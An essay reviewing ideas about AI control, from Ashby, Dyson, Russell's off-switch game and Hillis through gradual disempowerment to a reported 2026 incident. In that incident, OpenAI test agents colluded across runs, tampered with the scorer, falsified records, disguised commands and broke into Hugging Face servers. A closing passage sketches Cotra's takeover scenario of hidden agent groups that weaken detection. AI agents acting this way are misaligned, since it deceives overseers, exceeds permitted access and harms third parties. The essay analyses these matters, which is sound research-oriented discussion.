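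Ashby's actual law is narrower than Dyson's version. *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby's textbook of 1956, presents it as a game. A disturbance occurs, a regulator sees it and responds, and a table gives the outcome for each pair. Ashby assumes that if the regulator always makes the same response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. With 8 disturbances and one response, all 8 outcomes occur. With two responses, the regulator can bring at most two disturbances to the same outcome, one with each response. It can therefore reduce the outcomes to 4 but no further:

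minimum number of outcomes = disturbances ÷ responses = 8 ÷ 2 = 4

The law relates the regulator's responses to the disturbances that affect a chosen variable, not the regulator's complexity to that of the whole system. Ashby describes a gas-heated incubator in which a capsule swells as the air warms, which reduces the flame. The capsule is much simpler than the eggs, yet it keeps them at the right temperature.

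Even this limit is looser when the surroundings absorb some of the disturbance. If pairs of disturbances would have led to the same outcome anyway, two responses can reduce 8 disturbances to 2 outcomes. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* therefore rejects the common claim that a controller always needs as much variety as the disturbances it faces. A bacterium copes with a complicated environment using only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law a limited tautology that can mislead designers who treat it as an empirical truth. Ashby partly anticipated this when he wrote that his law owed nothing to experiment.

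Ashby also gave advice on very large systems. An ecologist who cannot control everything about an infection can still aim to control outbreaks. Disturbances also often repeat. If a water bath meets 400 disturbances in a year, each of one of three kinds, the number of possible sequences has 191 digits, but a machine with three correct responses can handle them all. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* recommends that an observer overwhelmed by information give up on knowing the whole system and look for partial knowledge that is complete in itself. For example, someone can be certain that the product of any two odd numbers is odd without calculating any products.

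This undercuts Dyson's argument for his claim about proof. A complete description of an intelligent machine may be as complicated as the machine, but a proof about one property does not require a complete description. Russell (2022) notes in *If We Succeed* that engineers now routinely verify computer chip designs with huge numbers of components before production. Proving that a machine is good is much harder, because nobody has a precise statement of what people value or a list of every situation the machine will meet. Dyson is probably right that no proof will cover goodness in general, but the difficulty of value loading, which Yudkowsky and Bostrom had already described, is a better reason than any law about complexity. His loophole is the most convincing part of the essay, and it does not depend on any of the three laws.

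### The dispute over analog and digital

Edge also held a Possible Minds conference in Morris, Connecticut, and published fifteen talks from it, according to Edge's *Special Events*. In his talk, *AI That Evolves in the Wild*, Dyson (2019) compared digital and analog computing to two kinds of infinity. Whole numbers can be listed one after another, but the points on a line cannot, and half a line has as many points as the whole. He suggested that digital machines are limited to the first kind of infinity, while all control systems in nature belong to the second.

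W. Daniel Hillis, a computer scientist, wondered whether Dyson was making too much of the distinction. "Oh, I'm definitely making too much of it," Dyson replied.

The others pressed the point anyway. Hillis said that analog and digital methods can both represent things to any precision, and that digital ones are usually more precise in practice but use a great deal of power. Half of an analog signal is not as good as the whole, because it contains proportionally more noise. Neil Gershenfeld, a physicist at MIT, added that reducing the random fluctuations in an analog signal takes more power, so a real signal never has the perfect precision of a mathematical line. Seth Lloyd, another MIT physicist, thought Claude Shannon had settled the question in the 1940s. Shannon had shown that a continuous signal with noise and limited power and bandwidth is effectively digital and carries a measurable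 number of bits. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that what mattered was how a system is organized.

These objections refute the comparison with infinity. Dyson fell back on the argument that an analog control system contains no program in which someone can "change a bit here and get a different outcome". Hillis observed that people mix up several ideas under the word "analog", including continuous signals and instructions built into a structure instead of stored separately. Only the location of the instructions matters much for control. Somebody can find and edit instructions stored in one place, but if the behavior comes from millions of connections, some of them between people, an edit to one part may have effects that nobody can foresee.

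Dyson's case still holds in this form, and the traffic map illustrates it equally well if every device involved is digital. But the lack of control becomes a matter of degree, because engineers can change a social network's code and get a different outcome, even if it is not the one they wanted. Dyson also no longer has his reason for treating neural networks on digital computers as mere simulations, which affects whether later language models support his view.

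Dyson was less persuasive about faith. He said the test of an intelligent machine is whether it is intelligent enough not to reveal its intelligence. No observation could count against that claim. When the art historian Caroline Jones asked if he wanted people to trust in the goodwill of AI, he said no, and that he was more suspicious than Wiener had been.

### Russell's uncertain machine

Wiener had warned about machines with badly chosen purposes and about organizations that use people as parts. In *Possible Minds*, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn address the first danger. Tallinn, a co-developer of Skype, foresees a runaway process that will probably kill everyone. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wants people to work out in advance what could go wrong. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, named his essay after Wiener's phrase about the purpose put into the machine, and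 has since set out a remedy in detail.

Russell thinks the field went wrong at the start by defining an intelligent machine as one that achieves a fixed objective. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes three principles instead: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it begins uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from human behavior.

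Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out what such a machine would do about its off switch. Suppose a robot is considering an action that it believes has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of costing the owner 10. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the owner decide. If the owner always decides correctly, the expected values are:

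act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

switch itself off: 0

let the owner decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot leaves the switch alone because it can learn about its own goal from the owner's decision. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips doesn't need that information.

The result weakens if the owner makes mistakes. Waiting is worth 5 with an error rate of 10%, but only 2 at 40%, which is no better than acting at once. If the robot were 95% sure that the action was good, it would bypass the owner at any error rate above 5%. In this example, the robot defers only while the owner is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A confident machine with a fallible owner is therefore dangerous, and a very capable machine might have good reason to be confident.

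Later work supports this reading. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes how a robot with too much certainty resists being switched off, while too much doubt makes it too inefficient to be useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is not fully rational, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty may not be enough. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points to a proposal by Thornley that needs no uncertainty about goals. The machine would have no preference between running for a longer or a shorter time.

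Learning preferences from behavior is also hard. A machine that assumed people were perfectly rational would conclude that someone who lost a chess game by mistake had wanted to lose. Preferences also change, so a machine could satisfy people more easily by altering what they want. Russell believes this has already happened. In Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, he blames simple algorithms that maximize clicks for moving the political views of hundreds of millions of people toward extremes.

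Russell treats the click-maximizer as a machine with a badly defined purpose. On Dyson's account, it is another map that came to control what it was mapping. The purpose explains which way the system pushed people, but it reached so many of them because of the network. A feed that was uncertain about its users' preferences might do less harm, but only if its owner cared more about satisfying those preferences than about getting clicks.

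Russell calls his machines "provably beneficial", which directly conflicts with Dyson's view. The proofs concern a simplified game, and Dyson's doubts apply to extending them to the real world. Russell is not hopeful about enforcing good designs, because people have done so badly at stopping malicious software. He also worries that people would become feeble as machines took over the management of civilization. A well-designed machine might stand back and insist that people make an effort, but effort is tiring, so people might choose machines that help a little more. This is the dependence Butler described, and a machine that respects human preferences cannot easily prevent it if people prefer it.

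### Hillis's corporations

Hillis starts from Wiener's warning about organizations. In *I Think, Therefore AI* (2015), he described governments and corporations as semi-autonomous constructions that were designed to serve people but then developed goals of their own. In *Emergences* (2019), another of the conference talks, he argued that these organizations are already superintelligent in some respects. A corporation can track the details of bills going through Congress in a way no individual can. It gathers resources, invests them in computers and AI, and uses these to gather more.

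Information technology makes this possible by holding large organizations together. An employee could once ignore a company policy that seemed senseless or unkind. When the policy is built into the software, the employee may be unable to solve a customer's problem even if he wants to. Hillis thinks of AI systems as the brains of these hybrids of people and machines. He said that Facebook's business model led it to help conspiracy theory groups, though nobody there decided to do so.

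He explains the lack of control with Ashby's law, in the same strong form that Dyson uses. Ashby did draw a similar conclusion about dictators, writing that Hitler's power to regulate Germany was that of one man. Likewise, a chief executive cannot direct everything a company does. But a government may need to control only a few things, such as how much tax the company pays. Hillis said the chance to tax corporations had already passed, because they had more influence over politics than individuals did. If so, the obstacle is political power and has little to do with Ashby's law.

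Yudkowsky's point that companies cannot pass on their traits does not weaken this argument, which requires only one company that holds together and accumulates resources. Hillis agrees with Dyson that nobody designed the outcome, but the corporations he describes have goals and seek resources, which makes them more like Bostrom's agents than like a traffic map.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik asked what had changed. The potter Josiah Wedgwood was already imposing uniform policies on his factory workers in the 18th century, she said, and since industrialization people had on average become healthier and better able to achieve their goals. Lloyd answered that in England life expectancy and average height fell between 1730 and 1850. Hillis replied that he counted railways and telegraphs as part of the same transition. He compared people to cells that joined a larger organism, gave up the ability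 to reproduce, and were generally better off. (Dyson had used the same comparison in 1997 to describe the end of freedom.)

Tom Griffiths, a cognitive scientist, offered a better answer to Gopnik. A company that pursues the same objective much more effectively than before exposes everything the objective left out, whereas its earlier inefficiency had protected people. On this account, Wiener's warnings describe one process, in which an organization supplies the narrow purpose and machines supply the competence. Hillis advised people to learn to control corporations first, which they can at least try now, because that ought to be easier than controlling a hypothetical AI.

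### Doubts about a takeover

The psychologist Steven Pinker does not expect intelligent machines to seize power. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he argues that stories of AI tyranny project "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Despots are products of natural selection in one species of primate, and an intelligent machine need not resemble them. This is a good reply to Hillis's prediction that thinking machines will be ambitious and hungry for power, but it does not answer Bostrom, whose argument does not depend on machines wanting to dominate.

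Brooks only partly belongs with the doubters. His essay *The Inhuman Mess Our Machines Have Gotten Us Into* describes the present situation as more complex than Wiener foresaw and possibly more pernicious than Wiener's worst fears. His worry is about problems that already exist, so it does not depend on a future machine taking over.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett begins with Wiener's remark that the machines are "helpless by themselves". In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, adapted from his essay for the book, Dennett (2019) takes this to mean that they are not agents. They extract patterns from what people have produced and have no goals of their own to reflect on. He worries that people will mistake such tools for colleagues and trust them too much. He would hold anyone who encourages undue trust legally accountable, and would license the systems' operators as governments license pharmacists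 and crane operators. To qualify, an operator would have to find the weaknesses and gaps in a system.

Dennett's reassurance depends on keeping machines as tools, which he says "will take some doing". He accepts that they could in principle become as autonomous as people, but argues against making them so. A machine with a backup copy would have little to fear from punishment, so its promises would not be credible.

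Even tools can leave people with less control, and Dennett's own example from biology illustrates how. Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but primates came to live largely on fruit and lost the ability. People adopt new tools in the same way, giving up what seems like little, and soon cannot manage without them. "Options become obligatory," he writes. Licensing operators could prevent many errors, but it would not restore an ability that everyone else has lost.

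## What trained networks and AI agents have shown, 2022 to 2026

Dyson's loophole was that people can build something that works without understanding it. Since 2022 this has become an ordinary way to make software. Engineers write the program that trains a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, but they do not write the model's rules for answering questions. Whatever rules it has are contained in its weights, billions of numbers that start out random and change during training.

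A model with a single weight is enough to show the procedure. It multiplies its input by the weight, which starts at 2. For an input of 3 the right answer is 12, but the model gives 6. The squared error is 36, and calculus gives the rate at which that error changes as the weight changes:

slope = 2 × (6 − 12) × 3 = −36

Because the slope is negative, a larger weight will reduce the error. The training program moves the weight by a small fraction of the slope, here 5%:

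new weight = 2 + 0.05 × 36 = 3.8

The model now answers 11.4, and another step brings it to 11.94. Training a language model adjusts billions of weights at once in the same way, and the right answer is the next word in a very large collection of text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

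Blaise Agüera y Arcas's team at Google made software that predicts the next word on a phone keyboard. He told Crockett (2025), in *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?*, that he had not expected larger versions to solve word problems. Most researchers thought that would take something extra in the code. He argues that predicting well forces a system to find methods. It can memorize the products of one-digit numbers, but there are too many products of three-digit numbers to memorize, so it has to find a way to multiply. These results support Dyson's loophole better than any evidence he had in 2019.

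*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, makes a similar point by describing AI as grown rather than crafted. Engineers understand how training adjusts the weights and can read every weight, but they cannot tell from them what the model will do. Dyson expected this kind of ignorance to arise with networks that had spread beyond any code people had written. He wrote in *The Third Law* that people keep control as long as computers need human programmers. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the same ignorance about a single company's model running on digital hardware. Its weights are stored in a file that anyone with access can edit, but it is hard to know which ones to change.

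The two books also use natural selection for different purposes. Dyson uses it to explain how code spreads with nobody in charge, which requires a population of programs that copy themselves over many generations. Yudkowsky and Soares use it as a precedent for training. Selection favored ancestors who left more offspring, and it produced people who like sweet food and sex. Those people then invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception, and they pursue things that used to go along with reproduction even when reproduction no longer follows. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model trained to score well may likewise end up pursuing something that merely accompanied high scores in training.

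This argument needs only one training run, so Yudkowsky's old objection that corporations do not breed accurately does not apply to it. But it has a different weakness, which is that engineers, unlike evolution, can test a model, change the training and try again. How much that helps depends on how well the tests predict what the model will do when it is more capable or in a new situation.

### The Riemann hypothesis and Dyson's claim of 2015

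On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

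This challenges Dyson's 2015 claim that no individual, deterministic machine will ever think as people do. A deterministic machine always does the same thing from the same starting point.

Claude learns and makes mistakes, which Dyson thought creative thinking required, but it is still a deterministic machine. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and picks one using numbers that look random, which a short program generates from a starting value called a seed. With the same seed, the same input and the same order of arithmetic, the model would produce the same words, including the same errors. Dyson conflated whether a machine's parts follow fixed rules with whether its reasoning is always logical.

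Dyson had a historical reason for linking creativity to non-deterministic computers. In his 2019 talk, he recommended Alan Turing's thesis, published in 1939, which he took to be about such machines. Turing imagined a machine that could consult an "oracle" for answers that no ordinary computer could work out, and he discussed the role of intuition in mathematics. But an oracle's answers are fixed and always correct, so an oracle is a poor model for a mind that makes mistakes.

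In principle, an ordinary computer could find any proof by listing every possible proof in order of length, but for a hard theorem this would take far longer than anyone could wait. Mathematicians need intuition largely to know where to look. Alpöge supplied some of that direction, but Claude got ahead of Alpöge near the end, so it also had some way of knowing where to look.

Dyson might answer that Claude is analog. He allowed in 2015 that thinking machines might be analog processes running on digital parts, and that digital computers might think "only by growing up to become analog computers, first". A neural network fits his broad sense of "analog", since what it does depends on its connections. On that reading, the proof supports him. But his claim then risks becoming true by definition, because any digital machine that succeeds at thinking can count as analog afterward. To keep the claim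 testable, he would need a rule for classifying machines as analog or digital before anyone knows what they can do.

Dyson's 2019 essay contains something close to such a rule, separating neural networks simulated on digital computers from those that evolved in nature. He also looks forward to chips with the network built directly into the silicon. By that standard Claude is a simulation, and the 2015 claim fails, at least for mathematics. But the standard is doubtful. The Long Now Foundation's *Life, Intelligence, Consciousness* points out that the same computation can run on silicon chips, on cogs or with pencil and paper, and that these are mathematically equivalent. Engineers routinely simulate a circuit in software and then build it as a chip. If the two behave identically, the difference between them may affect speed and power but cannot determine whether the machine thinks.

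The remaining phrase, "in the sense that we think", could refer to conscious experience, which proving a theorem cannot test, or to creative work, for which Agüera y Arcas proposed a test in advance. He told Crockett that a set of unsolved conjectures would make a "golden" test, because the answers could not be hidden in the training data. Any score above zero would show something both correct and creative. He also thought this was too strict a test of intelligence, since most people would fail it.

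Dyson was still arguing for analog computing shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He was the guest on AI and You's *095* (2022), a podcast episode of 11 April, and according to the host's description, he thinks today's computer companies are missing out on analog computing. He may have meant analog hardware, which the companies did without, or computation carried by connections, which they were already using.

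### Evolution among programs, and between programs and people

Barricelli had to write reproduction into the rules of his artificial world, but *Computational Life* (2024), by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, describes an experiment without such a rule. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes each. The computer repeatedly picked two strings, joined them end to end, ran the result as a program for at most 8,192 steps, and separated them again, without scoring the strings or rewarding any behavior. Ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, some of which copied bytes from one place to another, so a string could overwrite its partner or itself.

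After a long period in which little happened, a string that copied itself appeared within 16,000 rounds in about 40% of runs and took over most of the memory. This happened even with random mutation switched off, because the strings kept rewriting one another. No self-copying string arose in one very sparse programming language the team tried, where the shortest known self-copying program is much longer.

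The experiment removes one objection to Dyson, that replicating code always needs a programmer to start it. Agüera y Arcas went further in his interview with Crockett, describing the result as the emergence of purpose, since strings that propagate themselves persist while others disappear. He also argued that living things tend to join into larger ones, and that each merger lets more computation happen in parallel. That is very close to Dyson's position in 1997. The experiment itself shows copying and a takeover by whatever copies best, which is a long way from intelligence. Commercial language models also arose differently, through training that engineers designed and paid for.

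In 2025 the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked in the journal PNAS whether humans and AI could merge into a new evolutionary individual. Biologists call it a major evolutionary transition when units that once reproduced separately come to reproduce as one, as cells did in animals. In *What is Intelligence?* (2025), Agüera y Arcas similarly compared the future of human thought to the bacteria that became mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy.

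Such a transition would require more than dependence. Selection would also have to act on combinations of people and AI, and successful combinations would have to pass on their traits together. Today children do not inherit their parents' AI, and a company can replace the model for millions of users in a day. Useful partnerships can spread by imitation, as business practices do, but none yet resembles the tie between a cell and its mitochondria.

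### Losing influence by degrees

People can lose control without any of this biology. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, observes that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do this work, institutions will need people less and have less reason to serve them.

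In an invented example, a government collects 100 in taxes, 80 of it from wages. If half the workers strike, it loses 40 and has to negotiate. Later, machines do most of the work, and only 10 of the 100 comes from wages. The same strike now costs the government 5, so workers have much less leverage even though they still have the right to strike. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue and can neglect their citizens because they do not depend on taxing them.

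The changes reinforce one another. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money to influence laws. Governments that compete with other states have reasons to favor those companies, and AI-made culture can make the new arrangement seem normal. People usually correct a failure in one system by using another, for example by voting for rules that restrain companies, but this becomes harder when all the systems are changing in the same direction. Bostrom's 2004 outsourcing scenario was similar, though its customers were copied minds.

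The main objection is that if AI systems do what they are asked, people could ask them to predict this loss of influence and help prevent it. Voters and shareholders would still have legal authority at that point. On this view, the danger comes either from AI that does not do what people want, which is the problem Yudkowsky and Bostrom describe, or from a small group that takes power from everyone else, which is an old political problem.

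The objection shows that the outcome is not inevitable. It is weaker where each person or country gains by handing more work to AI but all lose if everyone does. An obedient machine might warn its owner of this and still recommend going ahead, because a rival will. But reliable AI could also make agreements easier to negotiate and verify. The argument therefore depends a good deal on whether AI helps people cooperate before those who hold back lose out to rivals, and there is little evidence on that so far.

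In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* in 2025, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued instead that people should stop thinking of large models as intelligent agents and compare them with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. Each of these lets people use information that many others have gathered. A market price condenses what buyers and sellers know about a product, and a model condenses a large part of what people have written. All of these technologies also lose some information and shift power toward those who run them.

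This is close to Dyson's account of search engines, but its conclusion is less alarming. Gopnik had already asked at the Possible Minds conference what was new about powerful organizations, and the history of print and markets suggests that societies can develop rules and institutions to deal with such technologies. But the comparison works better for a model that answers questions than for one that acts. By 2026 developers were giving models tools and a task and leaving them to work alone for long periods.

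### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of such agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a particular program through a particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called the flag, as proof. Some tasks were accidentally impossible to complete. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by an independent evaluator of AI systems and a colleague from another research group, describes what followed.

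OpenAI intended to keep the agents apart, but they all fetched software from the same internal store, and some noticed traces of the others there. On July 8 an agent with an impossible task began leaving messages in the store and asked for help. More than 50 agents joined within hours, and about 1,200 eventually did. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

The agents soon worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. OpenAI had not included a check on how flags were obtained, but the agents had read the research paper about the test and believed an automated scorer would check their records and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat the check they expected, by swapping the target programs for easier ones, interfering with the scorer or falsifying their own records.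 In about 7% of the records METR examined, an agent had appeared to run one command while actually running another.

The agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they hoped to find other ExploitGym runs there and learn how the scorer worked. On July 10 one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day it found a way to upload a dataset that made the company's servers return unrelated files, and another agent ran its own code on those servers. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had already been on the message board for some hours, over 90% joined quickly, although agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Activity fell on July 12, when many runs ended for reasons METR does not know, and Hugging Face cut off the last access on July 13.

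An agent-centered reading explains much of this. Training had rewarded high scores, and the agents pursued a high score when OpenAI wanted an honest test of their hacking skill. Credentials, computers and allies helped them do that, as instrumental convergence predicts. No agent needed to want power or dislike people. One reader of Ajeya Cotra's essay on the incident doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description, since the system may just have been trying very hard to complete its task. That description is reasonable, but Bostrom warned about this same mechanism.

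The reading explains less well how the agents treated one another. Cotra, one of the investigators, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that agents often helped their "peers" when it did nothing for their own task. Some risked certain failure to test an idea for the group. Part of this makes sense for an agent that cares only about its score, because agents that had already seen a flag improperly thought they had nothing left to lose, and recruiters used this argument on them. But caring only about score does not explain why agents that still had a chance volunteered. The agents also did not behave like Bostrom's patient deceiver, which hides until it is strong. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

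A distributed interpretation of the project starts with those relationships. No person planned the project, which grew out of a request for help. One agent did a lot of organizing, but METR estimates that it sent only about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents passed on tools and unfinished research, so the work outlasted individual runs. They developed conventions for claiming a job, vetoing a plan or telling others to stop. The group achieved things that METR thinks even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone.

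But a network of this kind does not explain why so many agents worked toward the same end. Unlike drivers using a traffic map, who have different destinations and are not trying to produce the overall traffic pattern, these agents shared an aim and discussed it. They were also less varied than their number suggests, because one internal OpenAI model was responsible for most of the activity. METR's investigation did not cover how training gave that model its persistence and its loyalty to peers, which both readings need to explain. Selection among the agents is an unlikely explanation, since the episode lasted only days.

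Dyson wrote in 2019 that little real autonomy had been observed in digital computers, and that it was dangerous to assume this would last. The July agents had plenty of autonomy, and they ran on digital computers, which he was inclined to worry about less. People could still end the agents' runs and cut their access, so this was not yet a loss of control. But the separation meant to contain them had failed, and OpenAI later said that agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May.

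Cotra thinks a similar group could go much further. In the essay, a personal view published in late August, Cotra expected that within about six months agents would be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Such a group could recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it, while the company handed over more of its work. Once governments and armies depended on the same AI systems, the group could take power by force. The first steps would require agents to hide from people, which the July agents seldom tried to do. The later steps require people to keep handing over work, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to happen even if no agent is hiding anything.
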